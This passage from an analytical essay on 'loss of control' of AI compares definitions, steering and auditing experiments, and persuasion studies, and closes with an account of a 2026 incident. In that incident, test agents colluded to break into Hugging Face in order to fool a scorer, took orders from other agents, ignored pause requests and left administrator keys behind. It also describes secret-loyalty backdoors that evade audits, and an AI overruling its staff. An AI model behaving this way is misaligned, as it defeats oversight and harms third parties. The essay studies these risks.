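The analyst then considers four ways the controller's own actions could be unsafe. The staff might fail to withdraw a faulty agent, change a good one needlessly, act too late, or put a faulty agent back too soon after withdrawing it. The analyst works backwards from each to find its causes. Some are ordinary human weaknesses, such as relying on the agent so heavily that nobody wants to turn it off.

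The sensor is a particularly weak point in this loop. Suppose the agent leaves a million messages unflagged in a day, and five of them concern a bomb. If the staff check 1,000 at random, they have about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing even one of the five. They would probably conclude that the agent was working well, and might do so every day until the bomb exploded, even if nobody in the loop had made a mistake or lied.

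One of the paper's scenarios is hard to classify: an AI understands the system's purpose better than its controller does, and refuses an order because it would breach a safety constraint. For example, staff might tell the agent to ignore the word "fertiliser" because it causes false alarms, and the agent might keep flagging it and catch a real plot. The system stayed within its constraints, so nobody lost control by STAMP's test, but the staff could not direct the agent, which is a loss of control under the EU's Code. The paper lists the scenario as a route to loss of control, which seems right because the staff are now mistaken about what the agent will do, and the agent may be wrong the next time it overrules them.

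Engineers can use STAMP before anything goes wrong. Controls tend to decay when there have been no accidents, because staff grow complacent and their understanding of the system goes out of date. An audit can find such weaknesses while the system is still within its limits. However, the paper analyzes only a simple control loop, without malicious people, interacting AI systems, or the managers and regulators above the controller. It also leaves open whether the method would work for an AI with general abilities at or beyond the human level.

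Someone also has to choose the constraints. In the example, the only loss counted is an exploding bomb, so the analysis would show no problem if the agency began using the same agent to watch journalists, even though the journalists might feel that they had lost control of a lot.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues include this dependence on point of view in their definition of control, which is a particular entity's ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. They call whatever the entity uses to reach its goals a system. An entity can be a person, a company, a research community or an AI that behaves purposefully enough. It can also be part of its own system. For example, the American government set the goal of putting a man on the moon, and parts of the same government then worked towards it alongside private companies.

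An entity has goals at several levels: ideals, such as a peaceful society, then strategic, tactical and operational goals. Whether it has lost control depends on the level of the goal. A delivery company that loses one lorry in a skid can send another, but if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, it has lost control of deliveries altogether. An entity is in control only if four conditions hold, and each can fail separately.

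The entity must first be able to set goals and to change them. A person in a coma can't do either, and a deadlocked parliament can't do so on the question that divides it. A drunk who decides to drive home can still set goals, but they work against everything else he wants. Chin and colleagues emphasize the ability to change goals. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can still have her holiday if she takes another road or books a later flight, but she may lose it if she insists on her original route, a goal she could easily have replaced. AI can make goals harder to change. A company that has spent heavily on an AI system built for one purpose may keep to that purpose long after it has stopped making sense.

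Next, the system needs a working control loop. Chin and colleagues divide it into sensing, decision-making and intervention, which is close to the loop in STAMP. Sensing fails when a bus company measures demand only through its app, overlooks older passengers and cuts routes they need. Decision-making fails when a commander facing a surprise attack has excellent information but cannot choose. Intervention fails when a doctor chooses the right antibiotic but it arrives too late. When AI takes over one of these steps, people can lose control because the AI makes errors or because they habitually defer to it.

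The system must also have enough variety in its responses, as Ashby's law requires. Variety can run out for less obvious reasons than a lack of power. A guard who passes a door every three minutes leaves it unwatched in between, however strong he is. An office that can easily handle any one request for information may be unable to handle a thousand on the same morning.

The remaining condition is that the goals of the parts agree with those of the whole. This can fail between levels, as when a driver who earns a bonus for every barcode he scans at an address scans them all and keeps the parcels. It can also fail between parts at the same level, as when one manager, told to cut costs, keeps dismissing staff while another, told to raise output, keeps hiring.

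The last two conditions are in tension. Rules that stop a driver from stealing parcels may also stop him from finding a way round a closed road. The company can give him more freedom and risk his using it badly, or give him less and leave him unable to cope with surprises. This tension, which tsvibt found in delegating to a creative agent, applies just as much to ordinary employees.

The four conditions don't depend on what an AI wants or whether it is in charge, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Several entities can also lose control at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces in 2025. A fault at one of these companies could stop thousands of customers from reaching their goals at the same time, without benefiting the supplier.

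### Whether this is too broad

Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, as they define it, is common. It happens when people miss trains, companies damage goods or governments lose elections. The term also covers the end of civilisation, and a term that broad does not seem very useful in a law.

Their definition is narrower than these examples, however, because it requires an entity to reach its goals reliably. They say explicitly that an entity can control a goal and still fail to achieve it. A commuter who catches her train on 99 mornings out of 100 has not lost control on the day she misses it, but she would if the trains began running at random. A government with an even chance of re-election never controlled the result, so it has no control to lose on polling day. Applied consistently, the definition counts a fall in reliability as a loss of control, much like a fall in Shepherd's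 success rate, but does not count isolated failures.

It is still very broad, because an earthquake or a strike can cause such a fall without any AI. Chin and colleagues suggest asking who has lost control, at what level, and whether they can recover it. They care less about whether failures happen than about whether the failures die out or spread upwards to more important goals. This gives them a scale that doesn't depend on money and would put permanent disempowerment near the top, but it lacks the threshold that a law on reporting incidents needs.

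In another respect, the definition is too narrow, because it ignores the goals an entity has given up. Chin and colleagues say that an entity is in control if it sets only plausible goals and has systems that can reliably reach them. By this definition, a prisoner who has given up every ambition except a daily walk in the yard, and always gets it, is in control. So is humanity if AIs have left it no decision except what to eat and it has stopped trying for anything else. Chin and colleagues do note that an entity with more variety can pursue goals that were once out of reach. They could repair the definition by also counting how wide a range of goals an entity could attain, as the measure of power in the loading-bay example does.

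### Four test cases

The definitions agree that control has been lost when an AI escapes, fights off every attempt to stop it and destroys a city. They disagree about less dramatic cases, four of which are especially useful for comparing the definitions.

In the first, an airline's chatbot promises a customer a discount that the company's policy forbids, as Air Canada's did in 2022. In the second, the warehouse dispatcher copies itself onto servers it isn't authorised to use and keeps working towards the owner's delivery target. In the third, a general seizes power and takes command of the AI systems that run the ministries, and the systems obey him faithfully. In the fourth, thousands of people ask AI systems for evidence to use in lawsuits, the systems do exactly as their users ask, and the courts can't check all the evidence.

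| Definition | Chatbot breaks one rule | Agent on unauthorised servers | AI obeys a usurper | Obedient AIs overwhelm the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes if read literally; no if it must be a systemic risk | Yes, if the owner can't reliably shut it down | No, unless "humans" means the rightful controllers | No |
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | No | Probably not, while it obeys its owner | No | No |
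| US Senate bill | Yes | Yes | Arguably, if its designers intended other goals | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation only | Deviation at most, while it does no damage | Probably not, however great the damage | No |
| STAMP | Yes, if the rule is a safety constraint | Yes, if a constraint forbids other servers | Depends on whose constraints apply | Yes for the courts |
| Chin and colleagues | Only if it happens often enough to matter | Not of deliveries, but of where the software runs | Yes for the people, no for the usurper | Yes for the courts |

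The chatbot is the easiest case because the airline can correct its instructions or switch it off the same day, and one wrong discount hardly affects the company's larger goals. It makes sense to call the wrong discount an error. If the chatbot kept inventing discounts after every correction, that would be a small loss of control, because the airline could no longer direct it.

With the dispatcher on unauthorised servers, the two kinds of control are almost completely separate. The owner still controls it through its goal, so if he names a new depot, the parcels go there, and if he orders it to stop, it stops. But he can no longer stop it by unplugging it, because the copy runs on machines he doesn't know about. He can shut it down only if it obeys him. A definition based on damage misses this, because the dispatcher hasn't done any damage yet. STAMP handles the case better, since the owner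 has a false picture of the system and one of his control actions would fail if he tried it. This should count as a partial loss of control, because the owner has lost one of his two independent ways of controlling the dispatcher and would lose the other if its goal changed.

The official definitions that look strictest leave out the most in the usurper's case. He can direct, modify and shut down the ministries' systems whenever he likes, so they are under someone's control, and their behaviour may pass every test that a developer would run. Companies often deal with such cases under a separate heading. The safety policy of the AI company xAI, as Chin and colleagues describe it, names malicious use and loss of control as its two major categories of risk. Like Carlsmith's distinction between rogue and obedient AIs, this separation is useful to engineers, and a fix for disobedience may even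 help a usurper. But the country's citizens have lost as much as if the AI had seized power itself, and "humans" are still in control only in the sense that one of them is. A law should therefore state which people it means by "humans". The defence industry's older usage already does this in effect, because it counts an army as having lost control of its missiles if the enemy can direct them.

In the courts, each litigant controls their own AI, and the trouble comes from the combined effect of their use. If a convincing forgery takes a minute to make and an hour to check, one determined litigant can keep 60 clerks busy. Chin and colleagues are right that the courts have lost control of something important, their ability to reach reliable verdicts in a reasonable time. But this is a loss of control because of AI, and calling it a loss of control *of* AI would lead people to look for the wrong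 remedy. Every system involved already has a working off switch, but only the litigants can press it, and the systems are doing what they asked. The courts would do better to raise the cost of submitting evidence or find a way to check it in less than an hour.

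## Experiments on steering AI models and people

The developer of a language model can direct it in three main ways: prompting it, fine-tuning its weights on new examples, and altering its internal signals while it runs, which is called activation steering. Prompting is close to control through goals, because the model works out its own wording. Activation steering is closer to control of components. Fine-tuning also changes components, but usually to change what the model tries to do.

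### Telling a model or adjusting it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared all three methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the models answered ten ordinary requests while one of the methods pushed them to include the concept. Another language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, responding to the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A model that talks about the bridge instead of responding to the request therefore scores 0.

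| Method | What it changes | Mean score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The words in front of the request | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | A small trained addition that acts on the internal signals | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | A small trained addition to the weights | 0.615 |
| Steering (ReFT-r1) | One direction in the signals, learned for each concept | 0.543 |
| Steering (difference in means) | The average signal with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
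| Steering (sparse autoencoder) | One feature from a dictionary that a program has extracted from the signals | 0.165 |

The averages combine different results from the two models. On the smaller model, prompting and the better fine-tuning method both scored about 0.71. On the larger one, prompting rose to 1.07 and fine-tuning only to 0.77. This difference would be expected if prompting draws on the model's own competence, since a more capable model can do more with the same instruction.

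The experiments also showed that a method can read a model's signals well but be poor at setting them. The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting whether a passage contained a concept, scoring 0.94 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1, but it steered the model badly. Steering harder didn't solve the problem, because with every steering method a stronger push made the model worse at answering the request.

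*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) offers a likely explanation for why steering has lagged behind prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt changes a model's signals strongly at some tokens and barely at others, and that popular steering methods fail to reproduce this variation. The difference-in-means method, for instance, adds the same amount at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate prompting by estimating how hard to push at each token, and its results on AxBench compared favourably with those of prompting. Control of components can therefore catch up with prompting, though here it did so by copying a prompt's effects on the model.

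Other results from 2026 also narrow the gap between steering and prompting without closing it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because their features were poorly labelled. With better labels, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA, but still not as well as prompting. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) beat the strongest earlier steering method on AxBench by 48% to 70%. It still did worse than prompting there, but did better than prompting on three other tests, of truthfulness, personality and emotion. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a reason for such mixed results. Steering matched or beat prompting on broad traits but fell further behind as requests became more specific, while prompting did about equally well throughout.

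Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting has a built-in advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That hardly matters to a developer who wants the best results today, but it limits what the comparison shows about control. A model has no reason to refuse to mention a bridge, so AxBench measures how well each method directs a willing model. A developer may need activation steering most when the model is unwilling, and prompting's lead on AxBench is little evidence about that case. Willingness is also a risk, because a model that readily follows written instructions may follow those a stranger manages to put in its input. The goal hijacking at the top of OWASP's list can happen this way.

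### Moving the target inside a network

The target intruder needs to change only one line because the dispatcher keeps its delivery target in a settings file. A trained network has no such file, but *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found a partial equivalent in a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand region. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the top right-hand corner instead.

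In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was 71.4% accurate. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues at least two goals and that its surroundings affect which one it follows.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. Eleven of these channels track the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from another maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. The researchers then increased just one of the 32,768 numbers, at a chosen point in one channel's grid, and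 the network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

This is about as close as an experiment has come to Tuesday's break-in. The researchers changed one component and left the network to find the route, but they could only partly retarget it. They had trouble sending it to places far from its usual path to the top right corner, and the edit sometimes had no effect, just as the cheese sometimes had none. Mini and colleagues measured success as roughly the typical probability of taking the right step on the direct route. In small mazes, this averaged 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all eleven. At 0.70 a step, a network would complete ten steps in a row without a mistake less than 3% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the cheese's position must also affect the network in ways the researchers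 hadn't found.

The edit also affects the network's behaviour only while someone keeps applying it, because the researchers changed the signals and left the weights as they were. Someone who steers a network this way has to stay connected, as the motor intruder does, even though she sets a target.

### What access to every weight gives

Changing a model's weights has a lasting effect. A person who can set every weight is able to control all of the model's components. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that this ability doesn't let her choose the model's goals at will, and so that control of components differs from control through goals even for someone with full access.

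Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow task also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it by fine-tuning models on tasks such as writing insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives typical figures for three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sporting data. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on 168 prompts outside the subject of their training, with eight answers to each prompt.

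Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. Only two showed it consistently across training runs with different random starting points, and larger models were more susceptible. Stopping the training earlier often avoided the problem. In a check with medical data, it prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of too much training.

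If they are right, a careful developer has less to fear, but she still hasn't chosen the model's goals directly. She has found out by testing when to stop training. She picks examples, and a training program adjusts the model's billions of weights until its answers fit the examples. Many settings of the weights fit the same examples but make the model behave differently elsewhere, so which setting she gets depends partly on what was in the model beforehand. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* The signals that test questions produced in a model before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

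Measuring the result is difficult too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misconduct in eight open models after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that the usual tests can count lost ability as misconduct. Saying that such a model has acquired a bad *goal* would be a further claim. A model that answers a quarter of questions badly may have no consistent aim, and scattered bad answers would be poor evidence of what it would do with a long task and some freedom.

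Access to the weights is still valuable. Someone who has it can copy in the weights of any other model of the same design, and so give the system whatever aims that model has. She can therefore produce an enormous range of behavior, but she doesn't know which settings of the weights lead to which behavior.

### Installing a loyalty and finding it

With enough examples, a trainer can still instil a narrowly targeted behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person against the model's apparent purpose. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to encourage harmful action in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The models were to behave as ordinary assistants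 with everyone else.

The behaviour appeared in about 70% of new test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those that did not, and at most 1% of those about a different politician. In a version whose training included no examples of when to hold back, these errors rose to 22% and 19%, so the precision had to come from the training data. Training the behaviour took about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed reply, took fewer than 1,000. A trainer evidently has to specify much more to get a disposition that responds to circumstances than to get one set reply.

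A model like this passes almost any test of obedience. Its owner can direct it, modify it and shut it down, and he sees nothing wrong until the right user comes along. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect a hidden objective. One group trained a model to have one, and other groups tried to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, methods that examine the model's internals could recover hidden objectives, while asking the model directly succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

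Lamerton and Roger's auditors could only talk to the models, using five standard techniques. They found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which circumstances would activate it. Once they knew the politician's name, their best technique exposed the loyalty in 7% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model. They collected only 30 answers for each technique and model, so the true rate could still be nearly 10% where they found nothing. An auditor without the name could try every combination of politician and circumstance, but with 100 candidates for each and 20 conversations per pair, that would take 200,000 conversations.

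Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were. When 1/8 of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the planted set. When only 1/32 was planted, one of the three with the highest rating did. These numbers are small, but one suspicious conversation may be enough to start an investigation. This defence depends on the data being held by someone honest, rather than by the people who installed the loyalty.

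Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as successful if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% using its best tool, which sampled the model's continuations of many different pieces of raw text.

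Success rates varied widely around that average. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had installed the behaviour. When models had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool worked more than 80% of the time. The tool helped far less when models had learned the behaviour from examples of it, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether it has a loyalty or how one was installed, so she can't tell which of these rates applies.

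AuditBench also tested steering on models that hide things. Pushing each model's activations in a direction associated with honesty reduced the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Another form of steering, derived from prompts that draw out confessions, helped with some of the models that had learned from documents. Activation steering may eventually be useful against models that hide things, but AuditBench gives little reason to rely on it yet. Sparse autoencoders, which were among the tools that had helped uncover the hidden objective in 2025, also gave little help in AuditBench.

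### Persuading people

Nobody can edit a person's signals or retrain her on 60,000 conversations. Experiments on controlling people with AI have mostly tested written persuasion, which AI systems are very good at. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four studies, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

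The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did. Ordinary people recruited online moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite debaters 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. When 43 of them returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them, they improved by one point, which could have been chance.

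The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write messages as short and as slow as a debater's. Its usual advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and 12 with it. Across all groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

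By checking the traffic report, the driver limits how much others can control her with false warnings. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, that limit largely disappears, at least during the conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found much the same with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Several leading models could substantially raise or lower belief in it, depending on which side the researchers told them to argue, so whoever wrote the model's instructions had most of the control. When the researchers told a model to say only accurate things, it became far worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to try.

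Persuasion also affected behaviour. In their fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can influence people while they use it for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of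 a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against each person's view.

The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 0.034. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by 1 point after the covert argument. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true shift could be zero, though a more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect.

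One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mention basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it connects easily with everyday talk about money and work. Only 0.04% of conversations on the platform were about abortion, so an assistant would have had very few chances to argue about it.

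The rarity of covert arguments doesn't explain the whole difference. The estimated effect on people who did receive one was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The passages that named basic income had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a remark at the end of an answer about household budgets can have little effect. People whose habits gave the assistant more opportunities to argue received more than twice as many arguments, but were no more persuaded.

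Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect minutes later, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people with an opening for a covert argument within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099. The researchers caution that this comparison is not a clean experiment, but it suggests that some of the tenfold difference arose because opinions faded before the survey.

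A company could tell its chatbot to argue more often and at greater length, but users noticed even the restrained version in the experiment. They were slightly more likely than others to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The motor intruder faces a similar trade-off, since the more he makes the robots do, the sooner somebody notices.

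### From an opinion to a person

Moving an average by 13 points, or even 21, is far from controlling anyone. Shepherd's success rate shows this more clearly. Among people who had opposed the AI's position, 48% supported it after the conversation, compared with between 24% and 34% for human persuaders. That rate is remarkable for a fifteen-minute conversation, but an AI trying to persuade one particular opponent would still have failed slightly more often than it succeeded. We would not say that a warehouse owner controlled his robots if they went to the right depot only 48% of the time.

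A person's opinions also only partly determine what they do. A voter persuaded by a chatbot to support a basic income may still vote for a candidate who opposes it, because she cares more about schools or because her family has always voted that way. Similarly, the edited target in the maze network had to compete with an older tendency to head for the corner. The donations came closer to controlling action, but people were giving from a bonus they had just received and could give away at most £1 of it.

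Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. A persuader gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while a manipulator bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. On this view, a persuaded person still controls whether to accept the reasons. The distinction is sound, but the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies could inspect the reasons and mostly failed to spot the false ones. Being able to reject claims protects people less when they receive 37 of them in 14 minutes.

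Small effects on individuals can add up to control of an outcome. Suppose a proposal is heading for 49.6% of the vote, and a chatbot that everyone uses raises support by one point, so the proposal passes with 50.6%. The company behind the chatbot has decided the result without controlling any individual voter, and it couldn't identify the voters it had moved. It can't ensure results in general, because it can decide a vote only when the vote is close and nobody is pushing as hard the other way.

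Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power measured in studies hasn't shown up in the world, although every campaign and intelligence agency can buy it. This is good evidence against large effects but weaker evidence against effects of one point, which would be hard to detect in an election result with hundreds of other influences.

### How long control lasts

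Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered about policies, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation study, people who had talked to the AI gave no more of a new £1 than other participants did. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory.

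Changes to a model's weights can last much longer. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training. New evidence, other people and second thoughts can keep changing a person's opinions, whereas a model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, and even then a hidden disposition may remain. This matters for anyone who wants to rule through delegates, because a loyalty in the weights doesn't have to be maintained the way a person's opinion does.

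A persuader could talk to the same person repeatedly. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants every week and found no sign that the covert effect grew over time, but the arguments were too brief and infrequent to show what frequent, long ones would do. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, and nobody has tested their 14-minute conversation every day for a year.

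Even that experiment would leave out the conditions under which influence is most likely to become lasting control. The participants were adults with opinions, friends and other sources of news, and they could close the chat window. If a person got her news, schooling and advice from one AI system, the effect might not fade, because everything that normally weakens it would come from the same system. Researchers could not ethically create that situation for an experiment.

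Experiments on models have a different limit. A researcher can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person, so she can measure precisely what it does in a short conversation. But Lamerton and Roger's models only had to encourage a user, not pursue the politician's interests for months, notice changed circumstances or decide what loyalty required in a situation their training hadn't covered. Their loyalty was already less reliable when an automated auditor led the conversation than in the researchers' prepared test conversations. A high success rate in short tests doesn't rule out losing control of the same model over a long task, and it gives little idea of whether an installed goal would survive as the model learned more.

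## What recent AI incidents show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Many of the agents ran for days, so the incident provides some evidence about long tasks that experiments with short conversations can't. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

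### How a test became a break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw in a program. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Its instructions said it would fail if it used anything other than the flaw named in its task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. It ran them without many of the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

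Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in shared software where other agents could see it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

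The agents apparently wanted to pass the test by cheating. They had quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of those 100, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how agents got the flags, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the ones they already had.

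The agents chose every step of the task OpenAI set, and they used unauthorised means to pursue a goal that was not quite the assigned one. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, so the means were part of the assignment, but the agents were trying to get a passing score. Training may have taught them to seek the score. OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate a program without seeing it, had broken into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The agent received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. The maze-solving network had similarly learned to head for the top right-hand corner as well as for the cheese.

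The agents also gave one another goals. One of them became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest.

In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent paused because attacking Hugging Face was not part of its task. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A message from an unfamiliar agent was enough to redirect it, whereas Tuesday's intruder had to get into the dispatcher's settings. METR reports that the agents' training to collaborate could explain this, though it did not investigate.

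However, nobody had firm control of the group. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. A few refused to take part in the attack. After some agents worried about impersonation, at least 19 began to publish keys that let others check who had signed a message. A signature could show that two messages came from the same sender but not, more importantly, whether that sender had any right to give orders.

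### An off switch that nobody used

OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point, and it had several reasons to look more closely before July 11, when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
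| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the shared software, which also erased the old message board, and restarted the tests |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and to connect its agents with the break-in |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shut down the research model and its close relatives |

In the safety engineers' control loop, the actuator worked but the sensor failed. OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

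How long the loss of control lasted depends on whose control is meant. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers for about two days. OpenAI failed to keep its agents inside their test for 12 days, from July 8 to July 20. Agents had first reached the internet on May 26 by exploiting a flaw. Counted from then, OpenAI's failure lasted nearly eight weeks, with a short break in early July.

The attack ended only partly because people stopped it. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but doesn't know what it was. Most of the activity had died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents a day later.

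Stopping the agents also did not undo what they had done. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier ones had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the shared software. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and rebuild a whole cluster of computers. Others could use the agents' access after they were gone, much as the target intruder could log off and still receive parcels.

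Better instructions might have prevented much of this. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the standing instructions and software that it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. That is a large effect for a method that doesn't change the models' weights. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

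### Was it a takeover?

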